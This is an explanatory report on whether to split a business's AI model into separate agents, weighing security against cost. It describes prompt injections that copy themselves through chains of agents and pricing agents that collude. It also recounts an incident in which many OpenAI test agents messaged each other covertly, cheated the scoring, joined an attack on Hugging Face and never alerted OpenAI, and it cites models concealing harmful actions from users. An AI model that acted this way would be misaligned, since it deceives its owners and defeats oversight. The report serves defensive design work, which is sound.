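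*Prompt Infection* (2024), by Lee and Tiwari, describes an injected instruction that copies itself. An agent reads a contaminated document and repeats the instruction in its output, and the instruction then takes over the next agent that reads it. Reid and colleagues add that a compromised agent may reword the instruction before passing it on, as some computer viruses change their form.

Even without a shared mistake, multiplying the two failure rates gives the wrong answer if one agent's failure can cause the other's. Suppose a hostile email takes over the mail agent 5% of the time, and the checking agent then accepts the mail agent's assurances in 80% of those cases. Both fail 4% of the time, even if the checking agent would have spotted the false invoice on its own. If each agent is independently compromised 5% of the time and a compromise always spreads to the other, both fail 1 − 0.95²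 = 9.75% of the time, nearly twice the rate for a single agent. The earlier limit of 5% assumed that neither agent could raise the other's failure rate.

Recent tests have found that such instructions can spread through several agents in a row. In *CARI* (2026), an attack passed through five coding agents, the longest chain tested, on all three models. Each agent carried out the harmful action, sending a dummy address to a test server, and then wrote the instruction into a new work file for the next agent. The agents shared no memory or conversation history. *AgentWorm* (2026) found that an infection can also last, because the instruction can end up in files that an agent loads at the start of every session.

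Spread doesn't require a technical break-in. As *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out, a compromised agent can just ask another for something, with a story that makes the request look authorised. The second agent then acts with its own legitimate permissions, like Hardy's compiler. The paper models the average number of further agents that each compromised agent takes over as

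*cq + c′p*

Here *c* is the number of agents the compromised agent can reach through shared logins or tools, and *q* is the chance that the attack succeeds that way. *c′* is the number it can send text to, and *p* is the chance that each one complies. In a large network, the attack tends to die out if the total is below 1 and can keep growing if it is above 1. An agent that can write to six others, each with a 25% chance of complying, has a total of 1.5 even with no shared logins. Reducing its contacts to two lowers the total to 0.5.

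The firm has only four or five agents, so it should worry more about particular links than about the average, because one step from the mail agent to the payment agent is enough to lose money.

These demonstrations took place in test systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) noted that nobody had reported real-world use of several full attack chains it describes, including one that activates hidden instructions across a fleet of agents. Researchers had demonstrated the separate steps of these chains.

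### Agents that cooperate against their owner's wishes

Much of the evidence on collusion comes from markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, describes how German petrol stations began widely using pricing algorithms in 2017. Where two stations competed, adopting them raised profit margins by 28%. Those algorithms were not language models, but language models can do something similar.

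In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could see each other's prices but had no other way to communicate, yet prices settled above the competitive level.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. When the instructions stressed profit instead, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and prices rose, which suggests that fear of retaliation was part of the cause. The main result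 held with the newer GPT-5.2.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round from a full record that included the competitor's prices. Agents moved toward competitive prices when they worked from summaries, updated their pricing less often, and faced agents set up the same way. These set-ups differed in several ways, so the summaries may not explain the whole effect.

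The market results show that language models can coordinate without instructions or a private channel, but not that the firm's mail and checking agents have a reason to. Each pricing agent was doing what its own firm had asked, at customers' expense. The mail and checking agents have the same owner, and neither gains if a thief gets £4,800.

Hammond and colleagues also call it collusion when agents whose interests coincide cooperate in ways people don't want. The firm could create this problem by judging both agents on how many invoices they clear by Friday. Both would then score better if the checking agent approved everything.

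In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in teams of agents with a shared goal, such as arranging hospital transfers or assigning software tasks. They gave two agents a private channel without telling them to favour themselves. With 11 of the 19 models tested, results shifted in the pair's favour, usually with little harm to the team's task. But even if the channel had no effect, 11 or more models would shift that way by chance about a third of the time. The channel may also have helped the pair coordinate honestly. In one sample message, an agent was only trying to avoid duplicating work.

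When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its own reward, 15 of the 19 models shifted in the pair's favour, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Even then, agents often planned to collude but didn't carry out the plan. In the hospital task, pairs colluded more successfully when one of them controlled the shared resources, a position similar to that of the firm's payment agent.

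The best evidence from a single owner's agents is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone. Many got tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages and worked together on ways to cheat the scoring. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026).

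No outside attacker caused this. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, and they were all trying to pass, though OpenAI did not want them to do so by cheating. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. Agents with the same owner can therefore still collude.

The firm's assistant is still very different from the agents in the test. OpenAI had turned off some cybersecurity safeguards, the main model was a research model it did not intend to release, and some agents ran for days. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. A few agents that process invoices are probably much more likely to make the same mistake than to collude, because a shared mistake requires no motive or plan.

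### Keeping the checks separate

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they could all use the same package store. The attack in *CARI* travelled in a work file. The firm therefore needs to list everything that one agent can write and another can read, including logs, calendars and folders of drafts. It should close the routes that no task needs and use code to limit the others to fixed fields, like the three on the payment form. Models can hide messages in ordinary text, and fixed fields leave less room for them.

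Separate memories remove one of these routes, but the receiving agent also must not treat another agent's request as proof of permission. Sub-agents commonly follow instructions from the agent that assigns their work without checking them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). *Parallax* (2026) proposes a stricter design in which each sub-agent runs in its own sandbox, can't read another agent's memory and can't start further agents. The system checks each sub-agent's actions as rigorously as those of the agent that assigned the work.

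Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and verifying agents' claims significantly reduced collusion. In the firm, verifying claims would mean that the payment program looks up the purchase order itself and ignores any statement from the mail agent that the invoice matches.

Large or unusual payments also need approval that the requesting agent can't influence or avoid. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that an approval screen may show one agent's general aim but hide what a second agent will do to achieve it. Their list of threats comes from AI-assisted analysis and expert review, not measurements. The payment program can easily guard against this threat by showing the finance director the exact payee, account and amount, taken from the form it will execute. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend refusing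 a request if nobody answers in time.

The approval should go to the director through a login that no agent can use, and the mail agent should not be able to choose a different approver. The same rule has to cover every way of moving money. If the staff agent could reimburse expenses without approval, an invoice the director had refused could be resubmitted as an expense claim.

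## What does splitting cost to run and maintain?

Every login, form and approval step in the split design adds to the firm's costs. Its agents may give worse answers because none sees the whole problem. They use extra computation and time to pass work to each other, and can lose or garble details when they do. Someone also has to build and update the boundaries between agents.

Most measurements of these costs come from systems that divide a task among agents to do it better or faster, and that have no reason to keep information from any agent. A security split deliberately withholds tools and data, which can reduce the number of tasks completed. Hu and colleagues, for example, found that CaMeL completed half as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent, though the loss was much smaller in CaMeL's original tests. But a security split may need much less communication between agents than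 a system built for speed or quality.

### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team. The comparison used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, and kept the prompts and tools the same.

In an independent team, the agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their answers without checking them. In a decentralised team, every agent debates with every other. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work, checks it and combines the results. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its other agents can message each other.

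| Task | Single agent succeeds | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

In financial analysis, the centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, and decentralised and hybrid teams gained nearly as much. In the planning task, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, with losses ranging from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent ones. Decentralised teams did best on web research and office tasks, but gained only 9.2% and 5.6%. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

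The financial task divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though neither job needed its own agent. The team used much of its budget on messages.

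Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computation, so each member of a team had less to work with. Teams might lose less on sequential tasks if a firm paid for more computation. The small differences in the table mean little, since the bug-fixing and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

Teams of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The statistical model behind that threshold explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of cases not used to fit it.

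For the 40-person firm, a monthly report on sales, wages and overdue invoices resembles the financial task. Paying an invoice is more like the planning task, because someone has to read it, match it to an order, check the account and only then pay. The firm has good security reasons to split invoice payment, but shouldn't expect the split to improve the work.

### Tokens and waiting time

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans a search and starts several sub-agents to carry out parts of it. According to passages Willison (2025) quotes, the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer.

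The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A single agent used about four times as many, so the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide, says teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent work. Teams use more because each agent needs its own copy of the context, and the agents also send messages to coordinate and summarise results for one another.

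Some of the 90.2% gain probably came from using more tokens. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Kim and colleagues held the budget equal and found a gain of at most 9.2% on a related test. The models and questions differed, so this is only suggestive, but a single agent with four times the budget would have been a fairer comparison.

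Anthropic also reported that running sub-agents and tools in parallel instead of in sequence cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. According to the later guide, however, teams often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more computation.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested the opposite change by turning three teams running on GPT-4o-mini into single agents with skills. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of subtask, which the model selects when it needs it. For example, a team with a solver and a verifier becomes one agent with a solving skill and a verifying skill.

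| Task | Accuracy: team → single | Tokens: team → single | Seconds: team → single |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 94% → 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 → 7.5 |
| Writing short programs | 100% → 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 → 3.0 |
| Questions needing several facts | 84% → 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 → 4.6 |

On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. The perfect programming scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because Li checked only that the code had valid syntax. The tests also used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, on tasks that needed no outside tools. The token saving is more likely to generalise than the accuracy, because one call that does three jobs sends the problem once instead of three times.

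A single agent can have too many skills. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that the model chose reliably up to a certain library size, beyond which its accuracy dropped sharply. Skills with similar descriptions made this worse, but grouping the skills so that the model chose a category first helped. Anthropic advises that an agent often struggles with 20 or more tools, though letting it search for tools as needed can help. The firm's assistant has four tools, so this is not a reason to split it.

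More importantly for the firm, Li's conversion works only if the agents share all their history and none has private information. The mail agent and the staff agent are separate so that neither can see what the other sees. Turning them into skills would save tokens by putting payroll and suppliers' emails back into the same context window.

Adding agents raises the total bill even when it lowers the number of tokens each agent uses, because the firm pays for all of them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents building a web application, but total tokens kept rising as agents were added.

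In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs. The two groups had different tasks, and the single agents had the ones that needed the most tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting saves tokens. The multi-agent runs still took the longest, at 203 seconds on average, compared with 68 to 184 seconds for the four groups of single-agent tasks.

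Conversation between agents can grow faster than their number. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for the number of turns *T* that *n* agents take:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent took 7.2 on average. They fitted it to averages for each arrangement, so the predictions for larger teams are rough. It also describes agents that discuss a task, but the firm's mail agent and payment agent never do, because one fills in a form that the other reads.

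Most of the firm's requests would involve only one agent. An employee asking about a payslip talks to the staff agent, which needs no help and has a shorter prompt than an agent serving everybody. If a share *s* of requests involves several agents, and each of those costs *m* times as much as it would with a single agent, the average cost rises by a factor of

1 + *s*(*m* − 1)

If a fifth of requests cross between agents and *m* is between 3 and 10, the range Anthropic gives, the firm's bill would be 1.4 to 2.8 times as high. The increase would probably be towards the lower end because the firm's agents exchange forms instead of holding discussions.

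Permission checks add almost no time when ordinary code runs them. Splitting OpenSSH into separate parts made a login only seven milliseconds slower, because ordinary code handled the checks between them. Having another model read, summarise or approve something at that point adds seconds.

The firm could recover some of the cost by using cheaper models for simple jobs, but this can lower quality. In a small follow-up on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model.

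### Anthropic and Cognition

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" the day before Anthropic described its research system. It set out two principles, quoted in *Context Engineering* (2025), that agents should share their full history, not just individual messages, and that designers should remember that every action carries decisions other agents may contradict.

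In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition co-founder Walden Yan gives the example of two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One draws a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other draws a bird from a different game. Both follow their instructions, but their work doesn't match because neither knows what the other has decided.

Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than their headlines suggested. Anthropic's sub-agents searched for information, which rarely causes conflicts, while Cognition's agents wrote code, and code written by separate agents often conflicts. Yan pointed out that successful coding tools already used sub-agents, but restricted them to reading.

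Both companies have since moderated their positions. In a later guide, Anthropic recommends starting with a single agent and says some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that better prompts for one agent worked just as well. It recommends multiple agents only for work that runs in parallel, needs specialised instructions or tools, or would fill one context window with irrelevant material. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that "the landscape is different" and that it had built some multi-agent features into Devin.

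ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises Cognition's new approach, in which only one agent writes while others review or advise. A manager can also divide a larger project among several Devins. *The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's interview with Yan and the developer Cole Murray, describes the practical arrangement as still one managing agent whose helpers work on separate machines. Letting the agents message each other freely had created chaos.

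Cognition's original remedy would defeat the purpose of separating agents for security. If the mail agent passed its full history to the payment agent, any instructions hidden in a supplier's email would go with it. The newer approach suits the firm better because the payment agent can be the only one that moves money, while the others supply facts.

One of Cognition's findings suggests that withholding context can help. Its review agent starts without the coding agent's history and finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, 58% of them severe. Cognition attributes this partly to the shorter context, since models make worse decisions as their context fills up. However, ZenML's summary gives no comparable figure for a reviewer with the history. The reviewer can also open any code it needs, whereas an agent behind a security boundary can't open what is on the other side.

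### Errors at handoffs

Kim and colleagues measured how mistakes grow under each arrangement. The last column here compares failure rates calculated from the success rates beside it. Those success rates match the averages for four of the six kinds of task.

| Arrangement | Average turns | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the work record | Failures compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
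| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The amplification figure of 17.2 estimates, from the tokens in each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong. They failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the other teams failed about as often as a single agent did. The amplification figure also had no significant effect of its own on success once the statistical model accounted for other factors.

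The paper's "overhead" percentages also need careful reading. The text describes them as increases in token budget, but the 285% for centralised teams exactly matches the increase in turns, from 7.2 to 27.7.

The orchestrator's checks caught some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone left out information they needed from earlier in the task in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Centralised teams also contradicted themselves less often. But teams make mistakes that a single agent can't, such as misunderstanding a message or doing each other's work. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which had the most complicated rules for communicating.

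O'Reilly's *Why multi-agent systems need memory engineering* reports that Cemri and colleagues traced 36.9% of the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs to agents working at cross purposes. This is a share of failures, so the firm can't use it to predict how often a handoff will go wrong.

A security boundary can cause a different sort of error because it is designed to remove information. Suppose the firm starts buying from a French supplier, which sends an invoice for €480. The payment form has no currency field, so the payment agent receives "480" and pays £480, even though both agents did their jobs correctly.

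A fixed form at least makes this error easy to reproduce and fix. The error is harder to reproduce when agents hand over work in sentences, because an agent may mention the euros in one handoff and omit them from the next.

Where a designer draws the boundaries also affects how much the agents have to explain to each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents divided by role into planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens coordinating than working. Anthropic recommends dividing work where the context is separate. By this standard, the boundaries between the firm's audiences are good ones, because an employee's payslip has nothing to do with a supplier's delivery. Reading an invoice and paying it are closely connected, so a boundary between them is the most likely to cause mistakes.

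### Keeping the boundaries up to date

The amount of code is the nearest thing to a measurement of the work needed to build a split. Splitting OpenSSH added about three thousand lines, and Jing's separation of duties took 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules. Neither figure includes the years of changes that follow. Kim and colleagues measured individual runs, as did Li, so their results leave out maintenance. Anthropic warns that every extra agent brings another set of prompts to maintain, but does not estimate the work involved.

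*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests judging an expansion by comparing two designs that differ by one agent. The firm can start by counting boundaries. It has three audiences (staff, customers and suppliers) and four tools (payroll, customer records, the inbox and payments).

In the first layout, the four agents have fixed routes, and the only message between them is the payment form. In the second, they can also question each other freely, as they did to answer Mr Reyes. Each agent can then write to the three others, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 one-way routes.

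| Boundary | Fixed routes | Free messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Between an audience and an agent | 3 | 3 |
| Between an agent and a tool | 4 | 4 |
| From one agent to another | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 19 |

If the firm tests each boundary with one message that should pass and one that shouldn't, it needs at least 16 tests for the first layout and 38 for the second. A fifth agent that could also message the others would add eight routes.

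Letting every agent message every other also undoes much of the separation, because a request from any audience might then reach any tool. Three audiences and four tools make 12 possible pairs, and fixed routes allow only four of them: staff with payroll, customers with their records, suppliers with the inbox, and suppliers with payments through the form.

The firm has to update the permission lists at these boundaries as people join, leave and change jobs. If nobody does, a payroll clerk who moves to sales can still see everyone's salary, and a new clerk can't work. Lists in different places also have to match, or the system will refuse ordinary jobs, as Jing's did.

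The message formats must change when the work changes. To pay the French supplier correctly, the firm must add a currency to the form, the program that checks it, the mail agent's instructions and the payment agent's instructions. It must also add tests for invoices in euros and for invoices with no currency. With a single agent, it would only need to update the payment tool and perhaps one line of the prompt.

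Some instructions appear in several prompts. If the firm extends its payment terms from 30 days to 45, the prompts for both the mail agent and the payment agent may need to change. If someone updates only one of them, the mail agent will promise suppliers a different date from the one the payment agent uses. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping shared rules in one file that a program copies into each prompt. Only the people maintaining the system should be able to change that file, because an agent that could edit it could change the other agents' instructions.

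Replacing a tool is simpler in some ways when only one of several agents uses it. If the firm changes its payroll software, it has to reconnect and retest only the staff agent. In the single-agent design, the new tool's descriptions and results enter the same context as everything else and could affect how the agent deals with any audience.

### The single agent's own upkeep

A single agent has no internal messages to maintain, but its deployer has to test its judgment. In the firm, any of the three audiences might try to use any of the four tools through the agent, so the firm has to test all 12 pairs of audience and tool. Fixed routes block eight of those pairs in code, whichever model the firm uses.

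Testing a model's judgment takes many conversations because it may leak only occasionally. If the true leak rate is 1%, there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no leaks in 300 independent tests. The firm needs about 300 clean conversations for each pair to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. That makes 3,600 conversations for the single agent and 1,200 for the split with fixed routes. Another model can play the users, as in Muses-Bench, so the tests can run overnight, but people still have to write realistic scenarios and read the failures.

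The firm has to repeat these tests whenever the model changes. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a firm that adopted each version would have run about 10,800 conversations. It couldn't safely assume that a newer model would be better, since OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The split design needs retesting too, because a new model might fill in the payment form differently, but changing the model can't give the mail agent access to payroll.

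Both designs share other upkeep. Yan says keeping an agent's working environment current, with the right software and credentials, has been a perennial problem since Cognition began.

Incidents take longer to investigate when the model's judgment is the only protection. The database can log a refusal if the staff agent tries to open a record it isn't allowed to see. But if a single agent gives Dana's salary to a colleague, the log records an authorised request followed by an ordinary reply. Someone has to read the conversation to discover that anything went wrong, then decide whether to change the prompt, the model or the agent's access.

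Over-refusal also takes up staff time. Suppose employees ask the assistant 50 questions a day and it wrongly refuses one in ten. If a colleague needs six minutes to answer each of those five questions, the firm loses half an hour a day, or 125 hours over 250 working days. Wrongful refusals take up staff time in a split design too, but the firm can usually fix one by granting a specific permission. With a single agent, the firm has to reword the prompt or change models, and must rerun the privacy tests each time because either change can make the agent more willing to answer the wrong people.

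## Do more capable models weaken or strengthen the case for splitting?

A firm that has split its agent's capabilities across several agents may wonder whether the next model will make that work unnecessary. A better model should be harder to fool, but the firm will probably also trust it with more. Simple arithmetic shows how these two changes compare.

### When a split pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker takes over the agent in a given year. *L₁* is the loss if one agent holds everything, *L₂* is the loss if the deployer has split it, and *C* is the yearly cost of the split. If *p* is the same for both designs, splitting pays when

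*p*(*L₁* − *L₂*) > *C*

The left side is the expected loss that the split avoids. The table uses invented figures for a company rather larger than the firm of 40.

| | Chance of takeover | Loss, undivided | Loss, divided | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2% | $1 million | $100,000 | $18,000 |
| Better model, higher stakes | 0.2% | $20 million | $2 million | $36,000 |
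| The same, with a fixed limit on the divided loss | 0.2% | $20 million | $100,000 | $39,800 |

In the second row, the model resists attacks ten times as well, but the split saves twice as much because both losses are twenty times as large. In general, if *p* falls by a factor of *a* and both losses grow by a factor of *b*, the saving changes by a factor of *b*/*a*. The third row assumes that code caps what a hijacked agent can spend, so the divided loss stays at $100,000 no matter how much else the company connects.

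But *C* can grow too, so higher stakes alone don't settle whether to split. Suppose the split costs $25,000 a year, half for upkeep and half for work that the divided agents fail to finish. At that cost, the company should keep its single agent with the current model but split with the better one. If the unfinished work has also become 20 times as valuable, however, the split costs $262,500 a year and the single agent is much better. For higher stakes to favor splitting, the damage an agent could do has to grow faster than the value of the work a split would lose.

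These are averages, so a company that could not survive a $20 million loss should be willing to pay more than $36,000 to avoid a 0.2% chance of it.

### What a better model changes

Better resistance to prompt injection lowers *p*. Bruce Schneier's post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the success rate of a single attempt fell from 0.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.2% with Opus 5. Schneier still thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general.

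Better judgment should reduce disclosures to the wrong person, and the same formula applies to those losses, but the evidence of improvement is weaker. In Muses-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol scored much the same as GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 5 leaked less than Sonnet 4.5 but refused more people it should have helped. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, found that models didn't reliably take extra care when a task was obviously about security. On two security tasks, attacks succeeded in 49.1% and 36.5% of runs, compared with 19.6% on average in the main results.

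Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a better model also gains less from sharing its work with other agents. That weakens one reason for having several agents, but it doesn't affect whether the agent that reads strangers' email should be able to send money.

On the other hand, people give more access to an agent that works well. The firm probably would not have let a chatbot from 2023 pay its suppliers. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that risks increase with capabilities because agents take actions in the real world.

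Agents also work for longer without supervision. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues wrote in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that most models were limited to software tasks of under three hours. A year later, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a longer task, an early mistake can do more damage before anyone checks the work.

It also exposes the agent to more text. Suppose ten hostile emails reach the company's agent in a year and each has a 0.2% chance of success, which gives the 2% in the first row of the table. A new model cuts the chance per email to 0.02%, but if the company then has it read ten times as much outside material, including 100 hostile items, *p* is again about 2%.

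Attackers can use better models too. OpenAI's GPT-Red was a better attacker than people, but training against it also made GPT-5.6 more robust.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how the deployer handles upgrades. If a firm upgrades its model without changing its permissions, *p* falls, *L₁* changes little, and the case for splitting weakens. The case may strengthen if the firm connects more tools with each upgrade.

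### Does capability bring resistance?

The best data come from a public competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, so they had an easier job than most real attackers. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

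Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be harder to hijack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3, where *p* is now the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if none existed). Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in success rates. With 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, which includes both a strong benefit from capability and a slight harm.

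*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, similarly found some tendency for more capable models to be more robust, but no consistent pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable abilities, but attacks succeeded against them at quite different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve in proportion.

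Dziemian and colleagues give an example of two models with similar ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini because Kimi could not process images and so skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer's screen. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in 16.2% of attempts in those scenarios. Without those attempts, Gemini would still have been the most vulnerable model, but by a much smaller margin.

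A test of Twin Agent gives a better comparison. In this design, by Hu and colleagues, the reading agent sends short hints to the acting agent. The test used 60 tasks in finance and customer record management.

| Model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Single agent | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Single agent | 96.7% | 26.7% |
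| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

As single agents, the two models were about equally good at the tasks, but attacks succeeded 16 times against Gemini and 6 times against GPT-5.2. With the split, attacks succeeded twice against each model. The numbers are small, and nobody had adapted these attacks to the split. Still, the split helped Gemini more, so choosing the more vulnerable model would have added less risk for a firm that used the split.

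Newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, still differ this much, and a buyer who looked only at general ability would have no reason to expect it.

Capability seems to matter more within one developer's range. In the competition, attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. When the models took the harmful action, Haiku concealed it 41.9% of the time, Sonnet 37.1% and Opus 23.7%. Dividing the success rates by these concealment rates implies that the three models took the harmful action in roughly 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of attempts.

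Opus took the harmful action only about a third less often than Haiku, and much of its advantage came from replies that revealed the attack. Those replies are useful to a firm that reads them in time to call the bank, but less useful when the agent works overnight.

Newer models from the same developer can also be much more robust. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the attacks were originally written against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes it look worse. But there were at most 369 of those, and even if all of them worked again, about 36% of the rest must have worked too.

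The reruns also showed that attacks that beat strong models often work on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. An attacker who can beat the strongest model therefore has attacks that could work against nearly any firm, including one that runs its reading agent on a cheaper model.

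Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its raw capability does. Training against injection isn't enough by itself. Meta fine-tuned SecAlign-70B to resist these attacks, yet it was among the open-weight models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. A capable model with the right training seems to do best, but a firm can't tell from a capability score whether a model had that training.

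Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Pooling those rounds would give a much better estimate of the correlation than 13 models can.

A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of reliability. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid following an injected instruction either by treating the text as information or by discarding it altogether. Both count as secure in an ordinary injection test. But if a supplier's email includes the sentence "Quote reference 7714 with your payment", a model that discards anything phrased as a command will pay without the reference, and the supplier will chase a bill the firm has already paid. A firm comparing models should therefore check that they use legitimate instructions in documents as well as resist hostile ones.

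### Ignorance and missing permissions

Capability also affects how well a split works. Some boundaries protect the firm by keeping information from an agent, and others by limiting what it can do. The firm's mail agent can't open payroll, so it doesn't know what Dana earns, and it has no payment tool, so it can't send money.

Now suppose the pension provider emails to confirm that Dana's contribution this month was £150, at 5% of her pay. That means she earns £3,000 a month, or £36,000 a year. A weak model might never work this out, but a strong one will do so easily if a colleague asks, and might mention it unprompted. Her salary is then no longer secret, even though the mail agent never had access to the database. But however well the agent reasons, it can't make a payment without a payment tool.

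How long a fact stays hidden from an agent depends on how easy it is to guess. If the firm pays round thousands between £25,000 and £64,000, there are only 40 possible salaries, and a job title rules out most of them. A random password of 12 letters and digits has more than 10²¹ possible values, and nothing in the inbox makes one more likely than another. The firm can keep a password from even a very capable agent by not showing it. To keep salaries, health information or negotiating terms from the agent, the firm also has to consider what else the agent can read.

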